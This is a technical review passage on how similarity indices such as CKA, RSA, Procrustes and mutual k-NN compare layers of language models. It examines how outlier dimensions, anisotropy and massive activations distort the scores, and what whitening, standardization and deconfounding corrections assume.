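Liu and colleagues do not conclude that the indices are flawed. The indices measure similarity between activations, not whether two models have the same features. RSA and mutual k-NN can also legitimately disagree, because RSA reflects all pairs of texts and mutual k-NN reflects only the closest ones.

Wolfram and Schein defend relying on one index with a similar argument. They claim only that mutual k-NN reveals some property that models share at corresponding depths and not at others, not that it is the correct measure. A low CKA between the same layers would not refute this, because CKA measures a different property.

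They also put more weight on the pattern of the scores than on their level. On random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models had similar neighbors, largely because the layers grouped strings with the same last few characters. The scores were high, but there was no diagonal. Without the pattern across layers, the high scores could have been mistaken for deep agreement.

This defense works well for the claim that corresponding layers share something. It is less convincing for the claim that similarity is equally high at every depth, because that claim compares levels of similarity across layers, and another index could give a different curve. The same problem affects claims of late divergence, since a fall in CKA shows that one kind of agreement declines, but not that the models have less in common overall.

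### Telling useful disagreement from error

If a disagreement between indices is useful, a researcher should be able to find its cause and change it. Wu and Khosla's weighted RSA is a good example because it changes how much nearby pairs of texts count but not the correlation formula, so the gap they found between local and global agreement can't come from switching to a different statistic. The gap may still overstate the difference, because nearby pairs cover a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation more.

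Disagreement between indices is more likely to reflect an error when it changes with a fresh sample of similar texts, or when an index gives the wrong answer in a case where the right one is known. Benchmarks that rank indices rely on cases with known answers.

A convincing test for late layers would apply RSA, Procrustes and mutual k-NN to the same texts and tokens at every depth. It would also include scores for untrained models and for copies trained from different seeds, because each index's expected value may change with depth. If RSA still fell and Procrustes still rose after accounting for these baselines, and did so again on new texts, the models' late layers would differ in the distances between texts while becoming easier to rotate onto one another. If the opposite trends disappeared, they would have come from the indices.

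## Whether a few outlier dimensions decide the score

Klabunde et al. and Cárdenas Piepereit both suspected that a few dimensions with very large values had distorted some of their scores. If they are right, an index meant to compare thousands of dimensions may in effect compare only a handful. Researchers first noticed the problem while studying cosine similarity, where it seemed worst in late layers.

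### Random words that point the same way

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports the average cosine similarity between vectors for randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the average would be close to 0. A layer whose average is well above 0 is anisotropic, meaning its vectors lie in a narrow cone.

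The words came from sentences in the SemEval tests of semantic similarity. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply until it was almost perfect in the last layer. The upper layers of ELMo and BERT were also generally more anisotropic than the lower ones, although BERT's last layer was less anisotropic than the one before it. Only ELMo's input layer, which does not use context, had an average near 0. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

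Ethayarajh also measured how similar one word's vectors are across different sentences. This similarity, minus the average similarity between random words, fell with depth, which suggested that a word's vector depends more on its context in upper layers.

### Splitting the cosine by dimension

A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so it's possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes:

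$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They tested GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (BERT with a revised training recipe), all with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. If every dimension contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 percent of the average cosine. The table lists the two most anisotropic layers of each model, followed by two older models that assign each word a single fixed vector.

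| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 95.1% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
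| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

One dimension can contribute nearly all of a vector's squared length, as dimension 667 does in XLNet's final layer. Its average value is 180, while the other 767 dimensions average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A value of 180 adds 32,400 to the squared length, and the other dimensions together add about 460.

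A single dimension can also dominate in early layers, accounting for 85 percent of the average cosine similarity in RoBERTa's first layer and 79 percent in BERT's second.

The cosine can still be informative when one dimension contributes a large share of it. If a dimension had the same large value for every token, it would push every cosine toward 1, but the other dimensions would still determine which pairs were more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the largest contributor and measured how well the cosines in the remaining dimensions explained the original ones. In the input layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, they explained 99.9 percent of the variance. They explained only 4.6 percent in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8 percent in XLNet's layer 12, so a single dimension almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 percent after one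 dimension was removed, but 23 percent after three were.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the five dimensions that contribute most to the average cosine. The average cosine then stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and a word's vectors in different sentences stayed consistently similar across layers. The apparent loss of word identity toward the output in Ethayarajh's results was largely an effect of those few dimensions.

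Euclidean distance, which RSA often uses, may depend less on outlier dimensions than cosine similarity does. Removing the highest-variance dimension from BERT's final layer left Euclidean distances that still explained 99 percent of the variance in the original ones, compared with 21 percent for cosine similarity. This contrast may be unreliable, because the paper's Euclidean and cosine results for RoBERTa are identical, which looks like a copying error.

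### Whether the model relies on these dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's predictions, which would justify their weight in the index. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

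The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens in that position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for other tokens.

The score depends heavily on which tokens supply the rows of the activation matrix. If every token has a row, a few first tokens may lie far from everything else. If each text supplies only its last token, a dimension that responds to full stops can separate the texts that end with one from those that don't, and two models might look similar mainly because both detect full stops.

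### What one large dimension does to CKA, RSA and Procrustes

None of the indices averages raw cosines over random tokens, but most of them give more weight to dimensions with more variance. In the four-input example, layer $X$ has the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$, layer $Y$ has $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the two share only $x_1$. Suppose we multiply $x_1$ by 10 in both layers. They still share exactly one of their two patterns, but linear CKA rises from 0.5 to nearly 1:

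$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2}=0.9999$$

Now suppose the layers share $x_2$ instead, and the enlarged column is $x_1$ in one layer and $x_3$ in the other. The shared pattern is now the small one, so the numerator drops from $400^2$ to $4^2$, which gives a CKA of 0.0001. Before the enlargement, this pair had the same scores as the first.

| Index | Before enlarging | Shared column enlarged | Unshared columns enlarged |
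|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| RSA, squared distances | −0.5 | 0.9998 | −0.51 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 1 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SVCCA changes abruptly because of its cutoff. The enlarged column has 99.01 percent of the variance, so the 99 percent rule discards the other column. If we had multiplied by 9.9 instead of 10, SVCCA would have kept both columns and the score would still be 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 under the version of the rule that sums singular values.

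Enlarging a column doesn't change mean CCA, which is invariant to invertible linear maps. Mutual k-NN doesn't change either, but only because $k$ is 2. The large column determines each input's nearest neighbor and the small column determines the second. With $k=1$, the score would be 1 when the shared column is large and 0 when the unshared columns are large. Outlier dimensions can therefore still affect neighbor overlap, though it is less sensitive to them than CKA because it depends only on the order of distances.

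Real layers have thousands of other dimensions to offset a large one. Suppose two layers of width $p$ share a single dimension whose standard deviation is $c$ times that of every other dimension, and that nothing else in them is correlated. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{c^4}{c^4+p-1},\qquad d^2=2-\frac{2c^2}{c^2+p-1}$$

With $p=4{,}096$ and $c=10$, CKA is 0.71, even though all but one of the dimensions are unrelated. The squared Procrustes distance $d^2$ is 1.95, close to its maximum of 2. CKA depends on the fourth power of the standard deviation and Procrustes only on the square, so a moderate outlier can make CKA high while barely reducing the Procrustes distance.

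Subtracting column means, which CKA and Procrustes normally include, removes a large average value but not a large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found this in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated the cosine after they subtracted the mean. A layer can therefore be extremely anisotropic by Ethayarajh's measure without distorting CKA, if the large coordinate is nearly constant. If that coordinate instead varies widely between positive and negative values, the average cosine can be near 0 while CKA is badly distorted.

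*Convergence Without Understanding* computes CKA on mean-centered activations and reports a drop in the later layers. Large variances that the models don't share in those layers could cause such a drop even if the models were still similar in most other directions. Cárdenas Piepereit's result for trained models also resembles the right-hand column of the table, since CKA was near 0.01 but neighbor overlap was substantial. As a precaution, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's activations on clean and altered text, removes the five highest-variance dimensions from both matrices before computing CKA.

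### Where outlier dimensions come from

In BERT-type models, each layer ends with LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their averages. A few coordinates met this test in layer after layer, including 308 and 381 in BERT-base. In a smaller BERT that they trained themselves, an outlier emerged after about 50,000 steps, around when the model's predictions began to improve.

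These models depend heavily on their outlier dimensions. Disabling two of them in every layer of RoBERTa raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.00. XLNet's loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. This is compatible with the small effect that Timkey and van Schijndel found in XLNet's final layer, because they changed one layer at a time and a dimension can be essential in the middle of a network but have little effect at the end.

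Kovaleva and colleagues also noticed that two copies of BERT-base published in different repositories had outliers at different positions and with opposite signs. That would matter for an index that matches individual columns. A rotation-invariant index depends on which inputs have large values in the outlier coordinate, but not on which coordinate it is.

Whether a few outlier dimensions decide the score seems to depend partly on token frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the magnitude of a token's value in BERT's outlier dimensions correlated with the token's frequency in the training data. This correlation peaked in the middle layers for dimension 381, while for dimension 308 it was strong in the early layers and weakened toward the output.

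To test whether token frequency causes outlier dimensions, researchers trained a medium-sized BERT from the same starting weights on three versions of the data. One version had a separator token after every sentence, another had about a tenth as many separators, and the third replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. They then tested each model with and without its most damaging outlier on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

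| Training data | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Changing the token frequencies nearly eliminated the effect. But the third model was also worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this might account for part of the difference. The second model also complicates the result, because reducing the frequency of one very common token made removing the remaining outlier more damaging. The researchers suggest that a model with a single outlier may depend on it more.

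If frequency is a main cause, separately trained models should have outliers with similar patterns across the same tokens, because the same words are common in all their training data. Outliers would then tend to raise similarity scores between models, as in the example with the shared column.

### Massive activations in larger models

Larger language models have an even more extreme kind of outlier, which appears at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 2,600 in a layer of LLaMA2-7B where the median magnitude was 0.2. They occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had such values only at the first token, while Mistral-7B and several other models also had them at further punctuation marks and at words such as "of".

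Massive activations hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent, but fixing them at their average values made no real difference. They work like a necessary constant and carry almost no information about what a text means.

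Centering would remove such a constant if it appeared in every row of the activation matrix, but with one row per token, it appears in only a few. In texts of 128 tokens, a value of 2,557 at the first token and near zero elsewhere gives the dimension a standard deviation of about 225, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the ordinary activations that Sun and colleagues measured. An outlier that large dominates both Procrustes and CKA. Any two models with massive activations only at the first token would therefore score as almost identical, regardless of their activations at the other 127 tokens.

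Averaging over tokens makes the value in an outlier dimension depend on text length. A value of 2,600 at the first token becomes 130 in the average of a 20-token text and 65 in that of a 40-token text. Last-token vectors mostly avoid this problem, unless the last token is one of the punctuation marks where massive activations occur.

The depth at which massive activations occur matters especially for claims about late layers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that outliers in layer outputs persist from the shallow layers through the middle ones and shrink in the final ones. If two models have these outliers at the same tokens, uncorrected CKA could stay high through the middle of the network and fall near the output as the outliers shrink, which would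 look like late divergence. If the models have them at different tokens, the score could be low in the middle and recover at the end. Gabriel and colleagues found this second pattern in transformers whose middle layers varied almost entirely along two directions. A curve of uncorrected scores can't show whether the models' shared content changed or only the size of their outliers.

Small changes to the input can move massive activations to a different token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop, but adding a start-of-text marker at the beginning moves them to the marker. Two studies of the same model could therefore have very different high-variance rows if only one included the marker.

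Models also differ in how large their activations become. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model the maximum rises gradually to only 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models whose middle layers had very large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance, while models with gradual growth needed hundreds. This difference alone limits linear CKA. If one layer varies along a single direction and another varies equally along 100, their score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the single direction is one of the 100. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some values in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and so become infinities.

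Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the abrupt onset to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward step. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model. When its value passes a threshold, the step's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of the step's last weight matrix. Those columns have very large entries in the outlier dimensions, so the output does too.

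### Outliers in the last layer

The last layer has its own outlier dimensions. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. In the last layer of each model, they found between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values on at least half of the passages. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, and none of the models had massive activations in the last layer by an established criterion.

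Setting these dimensions to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in a Qwen model and from 49.2 to 41.8 percent in Llama-3-8B, but by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that dominant dimensions matter little to the output therefore does not hold for every newer model.

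In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions toward common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those dimensions, OLMo-2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues think the difference may come from the type of model or from how each study defined an outlier.

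A late-layer score that reflects outlier dimensions therefore measures something the models use, but perhaps only a shared tendency to predict common words. These dimensions are also defined by their typical size, not their variance, so centering may already remove much of their influence on CKA.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

Ethayarajh linked anisotropy to contextualization, but a competing explanation is that the training objective causes it. Rare tokens are seldom the correct answer, so training keeps pushing their vectors in one direction, and the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin. Puccetti and colleagues likewise attribute outliers to skewed token frequencies rather than to the transformer architecture.

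*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested models that should not be anisotropic if token frequency were the cause. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no large vocabulary of rare tokens, yet they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. In speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional networks were not.

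They also propose that learning sharp attention tends to make a transformer anisotropic, whatever its data. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block, its attention became more concentrated on particular tokens. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and key vectors drifted along a common line, which made their dot products larger and attention sharper.

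"Inherent" is still too strong a word for the evidence. Two of the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines throughout. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention steps did not develop massive activations, so a small design change can prevent at least that kind of outlier.

Part of the disagreement arises because anisotropy and outlier dimensions are different properties. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in the speech model Wav2Vec, although Godey and colleagues found its second version anisotropic in every layer. In ViT, average cosine similarity was low, but disabling two outlier dimensions cut accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions produce the anisotropy of four language models. This is therefore compatible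 with an architectural cause, and it may not hold for every transformer.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) tracks how anisotropy develops across the training checkpoints of EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2. It also points out a limitation of IsoScore\*, a measure of how unevenly a layer's variance is spread over its principal directions. The score depends only on the sum of the variances and the sum of their squares, so it measures how much anisotropy there is but doesn't identify the directions with the most variance.

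Effective dimension, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, also doesn't determine CKA. In the four-input example, it is 1.02 for every layer with an enlarged column, but CKA is 0.9999 when two layers share that column and 0.0001 when they don't.

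## What standardization, whitening and component removal change

When a few large dimensions decide a similarity score, researchers can shrink or remove them before comparing the layers. Different methods of doing this can give opposite results for the same pair of layers.

### The formulas and their assumptions

Mean subtraction is the mildest correction. It replaces every row $x$ of the activation matrix with $\tilde x=x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average row. This removes the offset that all inputs share, on the assumption that it carries no information about how they differ. CKA and Procrustes normally include this step, and Euclidean distances don't depend on it, so it mainly matters for cosine similarity.

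Standardization also divides each column by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardization gives every dimension a variance of 1. This assumes that individual coordinates are meaningful and equally important. A coordinate that varies only slightly, perhaps just from noise, then counts as much as any other.

Component removal works on directions instead of coordinates. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, developed it for fixed word vectors such as those of Word2Vec and GloVe. After subtracting the mean, they find the $D$ principal directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$ with the most variance and remove each vector's component along them:

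$$x'=\tilde x-\sum_{i=1}^{D}(\tilde x\,u_i)\,u_i^\top$$

All-but-the-Top suggests, as a rule of thumb, removing about one direction per hundred dimensions, which would be 41 in a layer of width 4,096. This assumes that the directions with the most variance reflect something other than meaning. In the paper's word vectors, the top two largely encoded how common a word was, and removing the top few improved results on 21 sets of sentence-similarity ratings by an average of 4 percent. SVCCA assumes the reverse, so it keeps the directions with the most variance and discards those with the least as noise.

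A rank transformation replaces each number in a vector with its rank among that vector's numbers, so (0.2, 180, −0.5) becomes (2, 3, 1). This discards the sizes of the values and assumes that only their order matters. An outlier dimension can still count for more than the others, but not by much. If an ordinary dimension takes every rank equally often, its variance is about $d^2/12$ for vectors of length $d$. A dimension that alternates between the highest and lowest rank has a variance of about $d^2/4$, only three times as much. The Spearman version of RSA instead ranks the distances between inputs.

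Whitening equalizes the variance of all directions, not just of the coordinates. If the covariance matrix is $C=U\Lambda U^\top$, with the principal directions in $U$ and their variances in $\Lambda$, each row becomes

$$x_{\text{white}}=\tilde x\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

Whitening removes all differences in variance and correlations between dimensions, so using it means assuming that neither matters. Some versions keep only some of the whitened directions, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes for sentence embeddings. Whitening only the leading directions of two layers and then comparing them is essentially SVCCA.

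Partial whitening multiplies the centered activation matrix $X$ by a softer factor:

$$X_\alpha=X\big((1-\alpha)C+\alpha I\big)^{-1/2},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Partial whitening with parameter $\alpha$ is full whitening at $\alpha=0$ and leaves the activations unchanged at $\alpha=1$. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* uses it to move gradually from CCA to Procrustes. Using partial whitening assumes that high-variance directions deserve more weight than low-variance ones, but less than they have in the original activations.

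### The enlarged example after each correction

In the enlarged four-input example, layer $X$ has the columns $10x_1$ and $x_2$, and layer $Y$ has $10x_1$ and $x_3$. In the opposite case, the layers share the small column $x_2$, and their large columns are $10x_1$ and $10x_3$. The right-hand column of the table shows the first case with both layers rotated by 45 degrees.

| Correction before linear CKA | Shared column enlarged | Unshared columns enlarged | Shared column enlarged, then rotated |
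|---|---|---|---|
| None, or mean subtraction | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Standardization | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Removal of the top component | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full whitening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partial whitening, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Standardization and full whitening both restore the original 0.5. Removing the top component lowers the score from near 1 to 0, because it deletes $x_1$ from both layers and leaves only $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are uncorrelated. When the unshared columns are the large ones, the same step deletes those columns and raises the score from near 0 to 1.

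Ranks do badly here because a layer with two columns has only two possible orders, and the large column determines which one occurs. The effect would be much weaker in a layer with thousands of columns. But ranks depend on the choice of axes, and this is a real problem, as the drop from 1 to 0 after rotation illustrates.

Standardization has the same weakness. After the rotation, the columns of $X$ are $(10x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(10x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Both have a variance of 50.5, so standardization divides them by the same number and CKA stays at 0.9999. The correction helps only when the excess variance lies along individual coordinates. Outliers in trained transformers often lie there, but a rotated copy of the same model, with identical outputs, could get a different score. A better formula could avoid this only by being invariant to every invertible linear map, as CCA is.

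Whitening ignores all of those maps too, so it has the drawback that Kornblith and colleagues identified in CCA. If we add a third column to each layer that fills the last direction available to four centered inputs, the dot products between whitened inputs become

$$X_{\text{white}}X_{\text{white}}^\top\ \propto\ I-\tfrac14\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

whatever the original numbers were. CKA is then 1 for any pair of layers. Adding texts helps only slowly. With 10,000 texts, two unrelated layers of width 4,096 would still average about 4,096/9,999, or 0.41.

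Partial whitening avoids the automatic score of 1 but makes the result depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every number in the example by 10, the score at $\alpha=0.5$ falls from 0.80 to 0.50, because the identity matrix in the formula becomes negligible next to the larger covariances. Researchers can prevent this by first scaling every layer to the same total variance. Otherwise, in a model whose activations grow with depth, a fixed $\alpha$ would whiten late layers more thoroughly than early ones, and this difference in whitening could look like a trend in similarity.

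### What a correction claims

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a way to interpret these choices. Suppose someone wants to read a property off a layer, such as whether each text is about sport, by taking a weighted sum of the layer's dimensions. Let $z$ hold the property's value for each of the $n$ inputs. The best weights $w$ maximize

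$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top Gw$$

The first part increases as the readout matches $z$ more closely, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix $G$. Harvey and colleagues measure how well the best readouts from two layers agree, averaged over random properties that are uncorrelated across inputs.

If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the normalized average agreement is exactly linear CKA. Reading a low-variance direction takes large weights, so such directions contribute little to the score. If $G$ is the covariance matrix, the penalty depends on the size of the readout's output instead. Low-variance directions are then penalized no more than high-variance ones, and the average agreement for layers of equal width is the mean squared canonical correlation, which equals CKA after whitening. Partial whitening mixes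 the two penalties.

Each correction involves an assumption about which variation matters. Whitening treats low-variance directions as being as usable as high-variance ones. Standardization does the same for individual coordinates, while component removal treats the highest-variance directions as worthless. A more plausible-looking score can't show which assumption is right, so testing them requires evidence about what the model does with those directions.

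### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shared inputs can also raise a score, as outliers can. Two models that receive the same texts may place similarly worded texts close together in their early layers, even if they have learned nothing from training. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the similarity of lower layers.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder and remove it by regression. Let $K$ be the matrix of dot products between inputs in a layer, and $K^0$ the same matrix for the raw inputs. The corrected matrix is

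$$dK=K-\hat a K^0,\qquad \hat a=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The coefficient $\hat a$ gives the multiple of $K^0$ that fits $K$ best. Cui and colleagues subtract it in both layers, discard any negative eigenvalues that result, and compute CKA on what remains. Their method assumes that input similarity contributes linearly and can simply be subtracted. They checked this on an image network and found that adding higher powers of $K^0$ barely improved the fit, though it helped slightly in deeper layers.

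Suppose the raw inputs in the enlarged example already fall into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so that $K^0=x_1x_1^\top$. The regression removes the large shared column, and CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0. If the raw inputs vary along $x_2$ instead, the large column remains and CKA stays near 1. Component removal gives 0 in both cases, because it deletes the largest pattern whether or not that pattern is already in the raw inputs.

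The effect can be large. Cui and colleagues made two random versions of the image network ResNet-18 by adding heavy noise to its weights. Measured on 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

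They also tested how often the index distinguished trained networks from random ones at different depths. They compared 50 networks trained on one set of images with a network trained on another, and counted how many scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected none of the 50 when the random networks came from added noise, and 28 percent when they came from shuffled weights. Corrected CKA detected all of them in both cases. In the last two blocks, neither version detected any. The researchers suspect the deep layers really differ, because the two image sets contain different classes.

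Their only test on language models used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, which they fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of a sentence-similarity task. They expected fine-tuning on a language less like English to change the model more. Language similarity, measured by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the languages apart, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. The test covered only four languages. It also compared the model only with its own fine-tuned versions, so it doesn't show how the correction would affect comparisons between two separately trained models.

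If the correction works the same way there, it should lower early-layer scores more than late ones. Some of the apparent divergence with depth would then disappear because early layers had looked similar for an uninteresting reason, even though late layers had not become more similar. Whether to remove that similarity depends on the question, since it is a real part of what the layers contain but is misleading about what the models have learned.

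For texts, the raw input is also less obvious. A study that records only the last token could use that token's initial vector, but if every prompt ends with the same token, $K^0$ is zero after centering and the correction has no effect. Averaging the initial vectors of all tokens would capture shared wording better but still leave out word order. Two models with different initial vectors would also need either separate versions of $K^0$ or one that depends on neither model, such as a table of word overlap.

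### Corrections and human judgments

The main evidence that corrections recover useful information comes from Timkey and van Schijndel. They computed cosine similarities between word vectors at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with and without corrections, and measured their rank correlation with people's ratings of how similar or related the words are. The ratings covered 4,577 distinct word pairs from four datasets, RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences.

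Standardization helped most and improved the match nearly everywhere, except in BERT's early layers. Using ranks improved it in every layer of every model, though often by less. Mean subtraction helped considerably in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions have exceptionally high variance.

Removing the top seven components, following Mu and Viswanath's rule, generally worked but left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 poorly correlated with human ratings. Removing only one component gave a better result in RoBERTa, but no number made a significant difference in GPT-2's final layer. The need to choose $D$, the number of components removed, is a serious weakness of the method because a researcher comparing layers across models has no human ratings to tune it with.

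After simple corrections such as standardization, the late layers of these models matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier work had found almost no match in the final layers, which seemed to show that late layers lose word meaning as they specialize in prediction. The late layers still contained that information, but a few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity and obscured it.

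This tests cosine similarity within a model, not CKA between models. Two models could each match human ratings fairly well and still arrange most texts differently. CKA already subtracts the mean, so part of the gain from standardizing cosines would not carry over to it.

Whitening has had more mixed results on sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening improves average scores on sentence similarity. But *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) finds that the effect depends on the model and the task, and suggests that whitening may help only models that have not been fine-tuned. A comparison of nine treatments in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that full whitening lowered the average score of all five embedding models tested, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

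One reason may be that correlations between directions are meaningful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared word embeddings with people's ratings of words on semantic scales and found that whitening weakened the match. The paper proposes that this happens because people's judgments on different scales overlap, so forcing the corresponding directions to be uncorrelated removes real structure.

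Whitening reliably removes anisotropy. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it reduced the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to 0.001. This drop follows almost automatically from subtracting the mean, since vectors that average to zero can't all point the same way, so it isn't evidence that the new similarities are more accurate.

### The case for keeping outliers

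A correction is harmful if it removes variation that the model uses. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested this by fine-tuning eight small language models on five binary classification tasks, such as film-review sentiment. They then classified each example using only the highest-variance dimension of its sentence vector, according to whether the value was above or below a threshold.

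| Fine-tuned model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

On film reviews, using only a single dimension lowered GPT-2's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The single dimension did much worse in BERT and RoBERTa, although other high-variance dimensions sometimes worked in its place. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension was almost as accurate as the full model. Dimensions with higher variance tended to be more accurate.

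Removing the top component before comparing two such GPT-2 models could therefore remove most of what they had learned about the task. But the result applies to fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning may encode the answer in a dimension that was already large. Although GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, they may not have encoded anything about film reviews beforehand.

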